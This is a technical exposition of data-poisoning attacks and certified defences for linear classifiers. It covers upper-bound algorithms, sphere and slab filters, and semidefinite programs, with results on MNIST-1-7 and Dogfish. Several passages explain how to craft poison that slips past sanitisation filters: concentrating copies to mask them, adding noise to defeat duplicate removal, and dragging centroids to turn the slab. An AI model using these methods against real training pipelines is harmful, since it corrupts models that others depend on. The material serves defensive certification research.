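Suppose half the clean points are at x = 2 with label +1 and the other half at x = −2 with label −1. The classifier has a single weight θ and no intercept, the filter is a sphere of radius r around each centroid, and ε = 0.1. Every clean point has a margin of 2θ, so the clean loss is max(0, 1 − 2θ). The upper bound is

U(θ) = max(0, 1 − 2θ) + 0.1 max(0, 1 − 2θ + r|θ|).

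With r = 3, a point with label +1 can be anywhere between −1 and 5. For positive θ, the worst feasible point is (−1, +1), with a loss of 1 + θ. As θ rises from 0 to 0.5, the clean loss falls from 1 to 0, while the poison's contribution rises only from 0.1 to 0.15. Beyond 0.5, the clean loss stays at 0 and the poison's contribution keeps rising, so U has its minimum of 0.15 at θ = 0.5.

The algorithm finds this quickly. Take n = 200, which allows 20 rounds, with η = 0.1 and ρ = 1, and suppose the algorithm breaks ties by choosing (−1, +1). The first four models are θ = 0, 0.19, 0.38 and 0.57, and their bounds are 1.1, 0.739, 0.378 and 0.157. The steps then become tiny, because the model fits all the clean points and only the poison affects the gradient. In round 11 the model reaches 0.5 and the bound falls to 0.15. The attack is 20 copies of (−1, +1), and training on them gives θ = 0.5 and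 a combined loss of exactly 0.15. The duality gap is therefore zero, although the average regret over the 20 rounds is about 0.10. The proposition is loose here because it uses the average of all the bounds, including the large early ones, whereas U* is the smallest of them.

This attack attains the bound but does no harm. The learner chooses θ = 0.5, which classifies every clean point correctly with zero hinge loss. The 0.15 loss comes entirely from poisoned points that the learner does not fit.

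The wider the sphere, the harder the poison can pull on θ. The clean data pull θ upwards with a strength of 2, and poison at (2 − r, +1) pulls it downwards with a strength of 0.1(r − 2). The poison cannot win unless r is above 22:

| Radius r | Lowest U | Model after training with all poison at (2 − r, +1) | Clean points misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | θ ≥ 1 | none |
| 3 | 0.15 | θ = 0.5 | none |
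| 20 | 1.0 | θ = 0.5 | none |
| 42 | 1.1 | θ = −0.025 | all |

The table assumes ρ is at least 1. At r = 20, an attack attains the bound of 1.0, but no attack can cause any clean loss. At r = 42, U has its minimum of 1.1 at θ = 0. If the attacker puts all the poison, which amounts to a tenth of the clean data, at (−40, +1), the learner fits it with θ = −0.025. Every poisoned point then has a margin of exactly 1, and every clean point has a margin of −0.05 and is misclassified.

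This highly damaging attack has a combined loss of 1.05, slightly below the bound of 1.1. Poison at (−20, +1) reaches 1.1, but the learner could then equally well choose any model from θ = −0.05 to θ = 0.5, including some that classify every clean point correctly. The attack with the highest combined loss is therefore not always the most harmful.

The r = 42 case also shows why the attack should not simply repeat the last point the algorithm finds, which was another of the NIPS reviewer's questions. The worst point keeps changing near θ = 0, because it is (−40, +1) when θ is slightly positive and (44, +1) when θ is slightly negative. Over many rounds the algorithm collects these two kinds of point in a ratio of about 16 to 5, and this mixture attains the bound of 1.1. If the last point were (44, +1), repeating it would be useless, because θ = 0.5 fits it and all the clean points with zero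 loss.

### MNIST-1-7 and Dogfish under an oracle filter

Steinhardt and colleagues ran the algorithm on the two image datasets with the combined sphere and slab oracle filter. They raised ε to 0.3, which means 3,902 poisoned images for MNIST-1-7 and 540 for Dogfish.

| | MNIST-1-7 | Dogfish |
|---|---|---|
| SVM test error on clean data | 0.7% | 1.3% |
| Highest test error under any attack tried, ε up to 0.3 | at most 4% | at most 4% |
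| Upper bound on test error at ε = 0.3 | 7% | 10% |

The upper bounds depend on the approximations that link M to the test loss. On both datasets, the combined loss of the algorithm's attack nearly matched U*, so no other attack could have raised the combined loss much higher. The bounds were 7% and 10%, while the observed error was at most 4%. Since the clean loss was also close to U* except at small ε, most of this difference must come from other sources, such as the gap between hinge loss and error rate.

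If U(θ) is at most 0.1 at ε = 0.3, the highest loss of any feasible point under θ is at most 0.1/0.3, or about 0.33. A single linear model therefore correctly classifies every point that passes the filter, with a margin of at least 0.67. This fits Steinhardt and colleagues' explanation that the learner can easily fit any poison that passes the filter while still fitting the rest of the data. Because U increases linearly with ε for a fixed model, the same θ also shows that M would stay below about 0.34 even if the attacker added as many points as there are clean ones.

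Gradient and label-flip attacks both caused significantly lower test loss, test error and training loss than the algorithm's attack against the same filter. The gradient attack caused lower test loss even though it maximised test loss directly, while the algorithm maximised only the combined training loss. Label flipping seemed too weak, possibly because the only flipped images that pass the filter are ones a good model can fit anyway.

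The bounds would not hold if the poison could shift the filter's centroids. They also apply only to an SVM with a particular cap ρ on its weights. The NIPS reviewer noted that the paper did not report ρ or η, though its code is public.

Steinhardt and colleagues also simplify the problem in the attacker's favour by letting the poisoned images take any real values, so some of them may not be possible pictures. Restricting the attacker to valid pixel values would shrink the feasible set, so the upper bounds would still hold, but the attack that nearly attains them might no longer be allowed.

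Although the algorithm could choose a different location in every round, on MNIST-1-7 it placed most of the poison in a tight cluster around a single point on the boundary of the feasible set, all with the negative label.

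## How many distinct poisoned points an attack needs

Against margin-based classifiers, an attacker can often gather the poison at a few locations without weakening the attack, as in the tight cluster on MNIST-1-7. Training on m copies of a point is the same as training on one copy whose loss counts m times. An attack is therefore a list of distinct locations with a weight for each, and finding the locations takes most of the computation. At ε = 0.03 on IMDB, an attacker who designs all 750 reviews separately must set about 67 million word counts. With two locations, the attacker sets about 179,000 and decides how to divide the 750 copies between them. Biggio and colleagues moved their poisoned points individually and left open how to move them jointly.

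### One point against a fixed model

If the model and the filter are both fixed, the attacker needs only one distinct poisoned point. As in the calculation of U(θ), the attacker does best by putting every copy at the feasible point with the highest loss. This requires no fractional copies and works for any feasible set, including one restricted to whole-number word counts.

A real learner retrains after the attack, and the worst point for one model may be harmless to the retrained model, as in the one-dimensional example with r = 42.

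### Two points for any model within reach

Koh and colleagues proved that two locations are enough even when the learner retrains. Their theorem applies to a two-class SVM or logistic regression with a fixed data filter whose feasible set is convex for each label. If some set of ñ feasible poisoned points makes the learner choose the model θ̂, then an attack with at most ñ points, at no more than one location per class, also produces θ̂. The number of copies at each location may be fractional.

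In the proof, the learner minimises

(λ/2)‖θ‖² + L(θ; C) + L(θ; P).

The penalty makes this strictly convex, so θ̂ is the learner's choice exactly when the gradients at θ̂ sum to zero:

λθ̂ + Σ over C of ∇ℓ(θ̂; x, y) + Σ over P of ∇ℓ(θ̂; x, y) = 0.

The poisoned points affect only the last sum, g. Any other feasible set of poisoned points whose gradients at θ̂ add up to g satisfies the same equation and produces the same model. The attacker therefore needs only enough distinct points to make the gradients add up to g.

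The Carathéodory number of a set determines how many distinct poisoned points an attack needs. This number is the smallest c such that every weighted average of points in the set is also a weighted average of at most c of them. It is 1 for a convex set, which already contains all its averages, and 3 for the set of a triangle's three corners. For the surface of a ball in two or more dimensions, it is 2, because every point inside the ball lies on a chord.

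By Carathéodory's theorem, an attack needs at most d + 1 distinct poisoned points in d dimensions. This bound is useless for IMDB, where it is 89,528 but the attack uses only 750 poisoned points. Bárány and Karasev (2011), in *Notes about the Carathéodory number*, give conditions under which the bound is lower. One condition, due to Fenchel, is that the set is closed and bounded and no hyperplane can separate it into two parts, but this lowers the bound only to d. The gradients of a margin-based loss allow a much greater reduction.

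Koh and colleagues consider the set G of all vectors α∇ℓ(θ̂; x, y), where (x, y) is feasible and α is between 0 and 1. The vector g/ñ is an average of ñ gradients, so it is a weighted average of points in G. If G has Carathéodory number c, then

g/ñ = γ₁α₁∇ℓ(θ̂; x₁, y₁) + … + γ_c α_c ∇ℓ(θ̂; x_c, y_c),

where the weights γᵢ sum to 1. The attacker puts γᵢαᵢñ copies at each (xᵢ, yᵢ). Their gradients add up to g, and the total number of copies is at most ñ because no αᵢ is above 1.

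A union of two convex sets has a Carathéodory number of at most 2, because the points from each set can be replaced with their weighted mean, which is in the same set. It remains to show that the scaled gradients of each class form a convex set.

For the hinge loss, the gradient is −yx when the margin is below 1 and zero when it is above 1. At exactly 1 the loss has a kink, and any fraction of −yx between none and all of it can serve as the gradient. The scaled gradients of the positive class are therefore

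G₊ = {−αx : x ∈ F₊, ⟨θ̂, x⟩ ≤ 1, 0 ≤ α ≤ 1},

where F₊ contains the feasible inputs with a positive label. The condition ⟨θ̂, x⟩ ≤ 1 cuts F₊ along a hyperplane, so the inputs that remain still form a convex set. Now take two members of G₊, −α₁x₁ and −α₂x₂, and average them with weights γ and 1 − γ. The result is −αx̃, where α = γα₁ + (1 − γ)α₂ and x̃ is the average of x₁ and x₂ with weights γα₁/α and (1 − γ)α₂/α. (If α is zero, the result is just the zero vector.) Since x̃ is in the same convex set of inputs and α is at most 1, the average is in G₊. The same argument works for the negative class, which completes the proof for SVMs.

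In practice, the attacker can drop the poisoned points with margins above 1 and merge the rest of each class at their weighted mean. In the one-dimensional example, merging (−40, +1) and (44, +1) in the ratio 16 to 5 gives (−20, +1). Both attacks make θ = 0 optimal, but other models tie with it because the learner in that example has no penalty. The tied models range from about −0.025 to 0.023 with the original two points and from −0.05 to 0.5 with the merged point. Any penalty λ > 0 makes θ = 0 the only minimum in both cases. The theorem needs strict convexity to rule out such ties.

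Merging also preserves the poison's total hinge loss under θ̂, because the loss is linear where the margin is below 1. So two locations can also attain the minimax loss M if fractional copies are allowed.

Koh and colleagues state the theorem for an average training loss but prove it for a summed loss with a fixed penalty weight λ. If the learner averages the loss, an attack with fewer points slightly weakens the penalty relative to the total loss. Against an SVM, the attacker can avoid this by placing the spare copies at a single point with zero loss, which adds a third distinct point.

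### Logistic regression and more than two classes

The theorem extends to any loss of the form c(−y⟨θ, x⟩) if c is convex, increasing and twice differentiable, and the ratio c″/c′ never rises. For logistic regression, c(v) = log(1 + eᵛ), and the ratio is 1/(1 + eᵛ), which falls as v grows.

The condition ensures that merging never requires extra copies. Take two points of one class with weights γ₁ + γ₂ = 1, and let sᵢ = −y⟨θ̂, xᵢ⟩. Their average gradient is −yTx̃, where

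T = γ₁c′(s₁) + γ₂c′(s₂)

and x̃ is the mean of the two inputs with weights pᵢ = γᵢc′(sᵢ)/T. The worse the model fits a point, the more that point counts in this mean. One full copy at x̃ has the gradient −yc′(s̃)x̃, where s̃ = p₁s₁ + p₂s₂, so the attacker needs the fraction α = T/c′(s̃) of a copy. The condition on c″/c′ makes log c′ concave, which gives

log c′(s̃) ≥ Σ pᵢ log c′(sᵢ) = log T + Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ/γᵢ) ≥ log T.

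The last sum is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two sets of probabilities differ and is never negative, so α is at most 1.

The ratio T/c′(s̃) can be well below 1. For two logistic points of equal weight with s₁ = 2 and s₂ = −2, T is 0.5 and c′(s̃) is about 0.82, so 1.22 copies of the merged point replace the two originals. The attacker can use the freed copies to do more damage. Suya and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the best attack always uses the largest poisoned fraction allowed.

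For an SVM with k classes, Koh and colleagues use a loss that compares the score of the correct class with the highest score among the other classes. The gradient depends on the label and on which other class scores highest, so there are k(k − 1) convex sets, and an attack needs at most that many locations. This limit is 2 for two classes and 90 for the ten digits of MNIST. The proof does not show that an attack needs this many.

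### Whole copies and non-convex feasible sets

With two locations, fractional copies are a minor problem. Rounding changes each count by at most half a copy, which is under 1% of the 54 poisoned images on Dogfish at ε = 0.03.

Non-convex feasible sets are a bigger obstacle. The mean of two valid word-count vectors usually contains fractions, so merging can produce an impossible document. An approximate version of Carathéodory's theorem still applies, and according to *Tight Bounds for Approximate Carathéodory and Beyond* (2015), the number of points it needs for a given accuracy does not depend on the dimension. *Sharp approximate Carathéodory theorem and application to iterated Delaunay refinement* (2026) outlines the usual proof, which draws k points at random so that their expected value is the target. If the points lie in a ball of radius D, some draw has a mean within D/√k of the target.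 The k points have equal weight, so the attacker needs no fractional copies.

This guarantee is weak at realistic sizes. It requires about 100 distinct points to keep the error to a tenth of the radius, and the attacker adds only 124 points to Enron at ε = 0.03. A good attack on text may still need few distinct points, but that does not follow from these theorems.

### Four points when the poison moves the centroids

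The one-point and two-point results assume a fixed filter, so they do not cover one that depends on the data. Steinhardt and colleagues show that four locations are enough for the combined sphere and slab filter with estimated centroids and fixed thresholds. They hold the model θ fixed and look for the poison that passes the filter with the highest average hinge loss.

The poison affects this filter only through the class centroids. For the class with label y, let p be the number of clean points divided by n, and let the poison have locations xᵢ and weights wᵢ, also measured as fractions of n. If μ_y is the clean centroid, the filter uses

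μ̂_y = (pμ_y + Σ wᵢxᵢ) / (p + Σ wᵢ).

The attacker can replace all the poisoned points of one class that have positive hinge loss with a single point at their weighted mean, with their combined weight. The two sums in the formula do not change, so the centroid and the filter stay the same. The merged point passes the filter because the feasible set is convex once the centroids are fixed. Its margin is still below 1, where the hinge loss is linear, so the total loss is also unchanged. Steinhardt and colleagues describe the merged point as the midpoint, which is correct only when the weights are equal.

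The zero-loss points of a class can be merged in the same way, because their mean also has a margin of at least 1. Merging a zero-loss point with a positive-loss point, however, can reduce the loss. Two equally weighted points with margins −1 and 3 have losses of 2 and 0, an average of 1, but their mean has margin 1 and no loss. Each class therefore keeps one point with positive loss and one with zero loss. The zero-loss point adds no loss itself, but it can shift a centroid so that the positive-loss point passes the filter.

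The same merging preserves the gradient sum and the total weight, so four distinct points, with fractional copies allowed, can also reproduce any SVM that an attacker can reach against this filter. The thresholds must stay fixed, because a defender who resets them to delete a set percentage of points could get a different filter after the merge. With only four unknown points, the search for the worst poison against a given model becomes small enough for semidefinite programming.

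### Why concentrated poison looks normal

Concentrating the poisoned points at a few locations also helps the attacker get past several common filters. A nearest-neighbour filter deletes points that are far from their k-th nearest neighbour, and Koh and colleagues use k = 5. If more than five copies share a location, each copy's distance to its fifth nearest neighbour is zero, so the filter keeps them however far they are from the clean data.

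Two other filters are vulnerable to concentrated poison for related reasons. A loss filter trains a model on all the data and deletes the points the model fits badly. Fitting a repeated point reduces the loss on every copy, so fitting concentrated poison lowers the training loss more than fitting an isolated point does. A filter based on singular-value decomposition (SVD) finds the few directions that account for most of the data and deletes points with large components outside them. A heavy cluster of poison can make its own direction one of these and so avoid deletion.

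The sphere and slab filters are harder to fool by concentrating the poison, because a small amount of poison barely moves a centroid. With balanced classes and ε = 0.03, putting all the poison in one class moves that class's centroid by about 6% of the distance from the clean centroid to the poison. Koh and colleagues therefore required their gradient attack to satisfy the sphere and slab filters explicitly and relied on concentration to pass the other three. The nearest-neighbour and SVD filters gave almost no extra protection, while the loss filter lowered the test error on Enron by a few percentage points. A simpler attack that moved every point separately never raised the error on Enron above 10%, while the full attack raised it above 20%. The simpler attack also lacked two other improvements, so concentration may explain only part of the difference.

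Statisticians call this effect masking, in which similar anomalies form a cluster and hide one another (*Unsupervised anomaly detection algorithms on real-world data*, 2023). It remains a problem for newer detectors. *Outlyingness Scores with Cluster Catch Digraphs* (2025) reports that one of its own scores finds isolated outliers well but has little robustness to masking.

Koh and colleagues point out that an attacker can get around a defense that deletes exact duplicates by adding a little random noise to each copy. Against an SVM, the noise doesn't weaken the attack if the shifts cancel out and every copy stays feasible with a margin below 1, because the sum of the gradients is then unchanged.

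Deleting near-duplicates is only somewhat better. In high dimensions, many points can all be a distance δ apart while each is only about δ/√2 from their mean. The attacker can shift the points away from their mean at right angles to θ and to the lines joining the centroids to each other and to the poison. These shifts change neither the margins nor the slab constraint, but they move the points farther from the centroid, so the mean must be somewhat inside the sphere. With δ equal to half the radius r, the mean can still be 0.94r from the centroid. Dogfish has 2,048 features, more than enough to spread out 54 poisoned images this way.

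A stronger remedy is to measure how far a whole group is from the rest of the data. *McCatch* (Sánchez Vinces, Cordeiro and Faloutsos, 2024) does this with a detector that looks for small, isolated clusters as well as single outliers. It found a cluster of 30 confirmed denial-of-service attacks among 222,000 network-log records. An attacker who knew about such a filter could move the poison closer to genuine points, though the attack would probably do less damage. By default, the detector also ignores clusters that contain more than a tenth of the data, so it could miss the main cluster in the MNIST-1-7 attack at ε = 0.3, where poison makes up 23% of the training set.

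## Semidefinite programming when the poison also moves the filter

If a filter estimates the class centroids from the training data, each poisoned point changes both the classifier and the feasible set. Whether a point passes the filter then depends on the other poisoned points, so the attacker has to choose them all together instead of searching for a single worst location.

### How far poison can drag a centroid

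Suppose the positive class makes up a fraction p of the clean points and has the clean centroid μ. The attacker puts all εn poisoned points at one location x, with a positive label. The filter then estimates the centroid as

μ̂ = (pμ + εx) / (p + ε),

so the distance from x to μ̂ is only p/(p + ε) times the distance from x to μ. A sphere filter of radius r keeps the poison if

‖x − μ‖ ≤ (1 + ε/p) r.

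With balanced classes, p is 0.5. At ε = 0.3, the poison can lie up to 1.6r from the clean centroid, where it pulls the estimated centroid 0.6r towards it. At ε = 0.03, the limit is 1.06r. The limit is higher for a smaller class because fewer clean points counteract the poison. Spam makes up about 30% of the Enron e-mails, so at ε = 0.03, poison labelled as spam could lie up to 1.1r from the clean centroid.

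No other arrangement of the poison gets further past the sphere filter. If x̄ is the mean of the poison in the class, the formula for μ̂ can be rearranged as

p(μ̂ − μ) = ε(x̄ − μ̂).

All poisoned points that pass the filter are within r of μ̂, so their mean is too, and the centroid can move by at most εr/p. A poisoned point is then at most r + εr/p from μ, the same limit as before. Splitting the poison between the two classes makes each centroid's shift smaller.

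*Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (Kloft and Laskov, 2010) analyses a similar attack on a detector that updates its centroid after each new point. The attacker wants the detector to accept one malicious point and places each poisoned point a distance r beyond the current centroid. If the detector keeps all its data, i poisoned points added to n clean ones move the centroid by at most r ln(1 + i/n). With 0.6 poisoned points per clean point, as in the balanced example at ε = 0.3, that is 0.47r, compared with 0.6r for a filter that checks the whole dataset at once. The batch shift is larger because all the poison counts towards the centroid from the start, whereas the online attacker's first points must pass a filter that has barely moved. At 0.06 poisoned points per clean point, the two shifts are almost equal.

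Detectors that keep only a fixed number of points are less secure. For two of the rules for discarding old data that Kloft and Laskov studied, the centroid shifts by i/n times r, exactly or on average, where n is now the window size. An attacker who controls all the new data can therefore move the centroid any distance by sending enough points. Limiting the attacker's share of the traffic, or stopping updates when false alarms rise, makes the attack much less effective.

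### From a set of points to a distribution

Let F(P) be the feasible set when the poison is P. An allowed attack must satisfy P ⊆ F(P), meaning that the poison passes a filter computed partly from the poison itself.

This condition makes the set of allowed attacks non-convex. In the balanced example at ε = 0.3, one allowed attack puts all the poison 1.6r to the left of the positive centroid, and another puts it all 1.6r to the right. If the attacker puts half the poison on each side, the halves cancel and the estimated centroid stays at μ. Both halves are then 1.6r from the estimated centroid, so the filter deletes both. Under a fixed filter, a mixture of two allowed attacks would always pass.

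Steinhardt and colleagues handle the choice of poison by relaxing it. They treat an attack as a probability distribution π over labelled points. A real attack gives each of its εn points a probability of 1/(εn), while the relaxation allows any distribution. The upper bound for a model θ becomes

Ũ(θ) = (1/n) L(θ; C) + ε max over π with supp(π) ⊆ F(π) of E_π[ℓ(θ; x, y)].

Here supp(π) is the set of locations with poison under π, and E_π is the average over π. The filter F(π) uses centroids computed from the clean data plus εn poisoned points distributed according to π. A NIPS reviewer did not fully understand this maximisation, because the paper defined F for sets of points but applied it to a distribution.

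The relaxation still allows every real attack, so M ≤ Ũ(θ) for every θ. Like U, Ũ is convex in θ, because the set of allowed distributions does not depend on θ. The learner's part of the iterative algorithm therefore works as before, but the first step of each round must now find the worst distribution instead of the worst point. This is hard in general, but for the hinge loss and the combined sphere and slab filter with fixed thresholds, the merging argument reduces it to finding four points and their weights.

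### The semidefinite program

Let a₊ and a₋ be the two poisoned points that have positive hinge loss, one with each label, and let b₊ and b₋ be the two with zero loss. Steinhardt and colleagues call them support vectors and non-support vectors. The shares of the poison at these points, π(a₊), π(a₋), π(b₊) and π(b₋), sum to 1, so the attacker puts π(a₊)εn copies at a₊. If p₊ is the positive class's fraction of the clean data, its estimated centroid is

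μ̂₊ = [p₊μ₊ + επ(a₊)a₊ + επ(b₊)b₊] / [p₊ + επ(a₊) + επ(b₊)],

and the formula for μ̂₋ has the same form. Steinhardt and colleagues write it without ε, which leaves unclear whether their weights sum to 1 or to ε. Writing ε explicitly removes the ambiguity.

Now hold the four shares fixed. Each estimated centroid is then a weighted average with known weights:

μ̂₊ = c₀μ₊ + c₁a₊ + c₂b₊.

For example, with balanced classes, ε = 0.3, half the poison at a₊ and a tenth at b₊, the weights are about 0.74, 0.22 and 0.04.

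The whole problem now involves seven vectors. The four poisoned points are unknown, while μ₊, μ₋ and θ are known. Let G be the 7×7 Gram matrix of these vectors. The inner product of two weighted sums of the vectors, with weights uᵢ and wⱼ, is

Σ uᵢwⱼGᵢⱼ,

which is linear in G when the weights are fixed. The objective and all the constraints consist of such inner products and known constants:

| Part of the problem | Formula | Number of inequalities |
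|---|---|---|
| Average hinge loss, to maximise | π(a₊)(1 − ⟨θ, a₊⟩) + π(a₋)(1 + ⟨θ, a₋⟩) | none |
| Sphere filter, for each poisoned point x with label y | ⟨x − μ̂_y, x − μ̂_y⟩ ≤ r_y² | 4 |
| Slab filter, for each poisoned point x with label y | −s_y ≤ ⟨x − μ̂_y, μ̂_y − μ̂_₋y⟩ ≤ s_y | 8 |
| Sign of the loss, for each label y | y⟨θ, a_y⟩ ≤ 1 and y⟨θ, b_y⟩ ≥ 1 | 4 |

The sphere constraint on a₊ shows how this works. The vector from the estimated centroid to a₊ is

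a₊ − μ̂₊ = (1 − c₁)a₊ − c₂b₊ − c₀μ₊,

and its squared length is

(1 − c₁)²⟨a₊, a₊⟩ + c₂²⟨b₊, b₊⟩ + c₀²⟨μ₊, μ₊⟩ − 2(1 − c₁)c₂⟨a₊, b₊⟩ − 2(1 − c₁)c₀⟨a₊, μ₊⟩ + 2c₀c₂⟨b₊, μ₊⟩.

This is a sum of entries of G with known coefficients. The slab constraints expand in the same way. If the shares were also unknown, unknown coefficients would multiply unknown entries of G, and the constraints would no longer be linear.

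A symmetric 7×7 matrix has 28 distinct entries. Six are known because they are the inner products among μ₊, μ₋ and θ, including their squared lengths. Of the 22 unknown entries, 10 are inner products among the poisoned points and 12 are inner products between a poisoned point and a known vector. Finally, G must be positive semidefinite, which makes the problem an SDP.

The SDP has 22 unknowns for both MNIST-1-7 and Dogfish. Written in terms of pixel values, the same problem would have 3,136 unknowns for MNIST-1-7 and 8,192 for Dogfish, and the slab constraints would be non-convex. The SDP depends on the data only through the six known inner products, the class fractions and the filter's thresholds, so it also works in a kernel's feature space.

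However, the Gram matrix contains no information about individual features, so the SDP cannot require each pixel to be between 0 and 1. The attack it finds may therefore contain impossible images. The SDP's value for a given set of shares is still an upper bound for attackers restricted to valid images.

The sign constraints make the objective equal the hinge loss, but they are not needed to find the maximum over all shares. For any point, 1 − y⟨θ, x⟩ is at most the hinge loss, and counting a point's loss as zero never overstates it. The objective therefore cannot exceed the true loss of the chosen points, even if the signs are wrong. Dropping these constraints helps near θ = 0, where the algorithm starts. No feasible point reaches a margin of 1 there, so the SDP has no solution if it requires b₊ and b₋ to reach that margin.

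### Turning the matrix back into points

The solution of the SDP is a table of inner products, but the attacker needs actual points. Steinhardt and colleagues divide G into blocks, with the four poisoned points first and the three known vectors second:

G = [G₁₁ G₁₂; G₂₁ G₂₂].

Let K be the matrix with columns μ₊, μ₋ and θ. The poisoned points are the columns of

X = VA + KB,

where B = G₂₂†G₂₁ and A is any 4×4 matrix with

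AᵀA = G₁₁ − G₁₂G₂₂†G₂₁.

The symbol † denotes the pseudoinverse, which is the ordinary inverse when one exists. The right-hand side of the last equation is the Schur complement of G₂₂ in G. It is positive semidefinite whenever G is, so a suitable A always exists. The four columns of V must be orthonormal and orthogonal to μ₊, μ₋ and θ, though Steinhardt and colleagues state only the second condition.

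The term KB is the part of each poisoned point that lies in the space spanned by the known vectors, and it gives the right inner products with them. The term VA adds components outside that space, which do not change those inner products. Since VᵀK = 0, the inner products among the poisoned points are

XᵀX = AᵀA + BᵀG₂₂B = G₁₁,

as required.

This recovery needs up to three dimensions for the known vectors and four more for V. A Gram matrix of vectors in d dimensions has rank at most d, so an exact formulation would have to limit the rank of G to d. When d is at least seven, every 7×7 matrix meets this limit, so the limit can be left out without loss. More generally, every positive semidefinite n×n matrix is the Gram matrix of n vectors in n dimensions. *On the worst-case complexity of the gradient method with exact line search* (2016) uses this fact to analyse an optimisation algorithm.

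Other analyses of optimisation algorithms rely on the same fact. *Smooth Strongly Convex Interpolation and Exact Worst-case Performance of First-order Methods* (2015) computes an algorithm's worst performance after N steps with an SDP over a matrix of size N + 2, and proves that the answer is exact in N + 2 or more dimensions. With too few dimensions, an exact answer requires keeping the rank condition, and *Exact Worst-case Performance of First-order Methods for Composite Convex Optimization* (2015) notes that its problem is then NP-hard in general. In the poisoning problem, dropping the rank condition in fewer than seven dimensions would still give an upper bound for the chosen shares, but the recovered points might not fit in the feature space. This does not affect MNIST-1-7, which has 784 features, or Dogfish, which has 2,048.

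### Searching over the shares

The SDP finds the worst locations for one fixed division of the poison. Because the four shares sum to 1, only three are free, and Steinhardt and colleagues search over them by random sampling. Each round of the modified algorithm has four steps:

1. Draw many sets of shares at random, solve the SDP for each set, and keep the solution with the highest average loss.
2. Multiply that loss by ε and add the clean loss of θ to estimate Ũ(θ).
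3. Recover the four points and update θ, using the gradient of the clean loss plus ε times the average gradient of the four points, weighted by their shares.
4. Draw εn points at random from the distribution as a candidate attack.

At the end, Steinhardt and colleagues keep the most damaging candidate.

Step 4 can fail if the poison lies exactly on the edge of the feasible set. Suppose π puts half the poison at one location. The attacker draws 54 points for Dogfish at ε = 0.03, and in a random draw of that size the actual share typically differs from one half by about 7 percentage points. If the share is too low, the centroid moves less than planned, and the filter may delete every copy at that location. The attacker can avoid this by rounding the shares to whole copies instead of drawing at random, and by keeping the poison slightly inside the edge.

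### Why the result is not a full certificate

The random search weakens the bound. Every set of shares it tries gives a loss that some allowed distribution attains, so the search cannot exceed the maximum but may fall short of it. If it does, the computed value may be below Ũ(θ), and possibly below M. This follows from how the algorithm works; no experiment has shown the bound failing on a particular dataset.

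Steinhardt and colleagues recommend a "sufficiently large" number of samples, but many may be needed if the best attack concentrates its poison. If the divisions of poison are sampled uniformly, only one in a thousand puts more than 90% of the poison at a given location, so a hundred samples would include no such division about 90% of the time. The attack found on MNIST-1-7 puts almost all its poison at one location. Solving the SDP separately for attacks with only one or two locations would cover many of these cases.

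Keeping the lowest bound from all rounds makes the problem worse here, because that bound tends to come from a round in which the search fell far short of the maximum. The same practice is safe against a fixed filter.

A grid over the shares in steps of 5 percentage points would have 1,771 combinations, but the defender would also need a limit on how much the worst loss can rise between neighbouring grid points. Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*, call a certification method sound if every guarantee it gives is valid. The random search is not sound in this sense. Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues instead find the global optimum of a single problem that includes the poisoning, the training and the test. This optimum bounds the effect of every attack within their threat model, but they have achieved exact certification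 only for small linear models.

The second weakness is that the duality gap is no longer guaranteed to be small. The guarantee applies to an attack that pools the worst points from every round, and a moving filter may delete such a mixture, as it did with the left and right poison. Steinhardt and colleagues therefore take each candidate attack from a single round. Each candidate is the worst attack found against that round's model, but the learner may do much better after retraining.

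Even with an exact search over the shares, the lowest value of Ũ(θ) could be well above M. It equals the loss an attacker could force by freely mixing allowed attacks if the filter checked each one as though it were the only attack. The real filter checks all the poison at once, so M may be lower. The bound would then be loose but still valid, whereas the random search can make it invalid. Steinhardt and colleagues acknowledge that the method has no rigorous guarantees but report that it often gives good bounds and attacks in practice. Another NIPS reviewer warned that the word "certificate" might mislead readers because it has a strong meaning in complexity theory.

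A defender can get a cruder but valid bound by widening the filter, assuming fixed thresholds. Suppose the classes are balanced, both spheres have radius r, both slabs have threshold s, and the clean centroids are a distance D apart. The poison can move the two estimated centroids by at most εr/p in total. Any poison that passes the moving filter therefore also passes a fixed filter around the clean centroids with sphere radius

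r + εr/p

and slab threshold

s + (εr/p)(r + D).

The algorithm for fixed filters then gives a valid upper bound without any random search. If r = D and ε = 0.03, the wider threshold allows an extra displacement of 0.12D along the line between the centroids. At ε = 0.3 this rises to 1.2D, so the slab filter hardly restricts the attacker and the bound is likely to be very loose.

Some later certificates cover more adaptive attackers but still assume a fixed feasible set. Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025), in *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, consider an attacker who watches a model learn from a stream of data and chooses each poisoned point in response. They use weak duality to show that, for any function λ of the model, the long-run average loss is at most the highest value of

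E[λ(θ′)] + ℓ(θ) − λ(θ)

over all models θ and allowed poisoned points, where ℓ(θ) is the attacker's objective and θ′ is the model after one more update. The two λ terms cancel on average in the long run, so every λ gives a valid bound, just as every θ does for M. The allowed points come from a set that does not change, however, so the theorem does not cover a filter whose centroids move with the data.

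### MNIST-1-7 and Dogfish with estimated centroids

Steinhardt and colleagues tested the modified algorithm on the two image datasets. Under the oracle filter, no attack they tried had raised the test error above 4%. With estimated centroids, attacks at ε = 0.3 did far more damage:

| | MNIST-1-7 | Dogfish |
|---|---|---|
| Test hinge loss without poison | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Test hinge loss at ε = 0.3 | 0.69 | 0.59 |
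| Test error without poison | 1% | 1% |
| Test error at ε = 0.3 | 40% | 22% |

These figures come from models trained on concrete attacks, so they do not depend on the upper bound. On MNIST-1-7, the test loss is more than ten times the loss under the oracle filter. The MNIST-1-7 attack could again use impossible pixel values, so an attacker limited to real pictures might do less damage.

The main cause is the slab filter. On MNIST-1-7, the heavy cluster of poison shifts the centroid of its own class, which turns the line between the two estimated centroids and the slab with it. The poison can then lie far beyond the other class's centroid, well outside the original feasible set. The sphere filter is too loose to stop this by itself.

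An example shows how far poison can turn the slab. Let the clean centroids be 1 unit apart, with balanced classes and ε = 0.3. The attacker gives all the poison a positive label and puts it at one point, 1.29 units from the negative centroid in a direction perpendicular to the line between the centroids. Measured along that line, the poison is 1 unit from the positive centroid, so an oracle slab filter would delete it unless the threshold were very loose.

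With estimated centroids, the positive centroid moves 37.5% of the way towards the poison, which turns the line between the centroids by 38 degrees. The line is now perpendicular to the direction from the estimated positive centroid to the poison, so the inner product in the slab formula is zero and the poison passes the slab filter at any threshold. The sphere filter also keeps the poison if its radius is at least 1.02 units.

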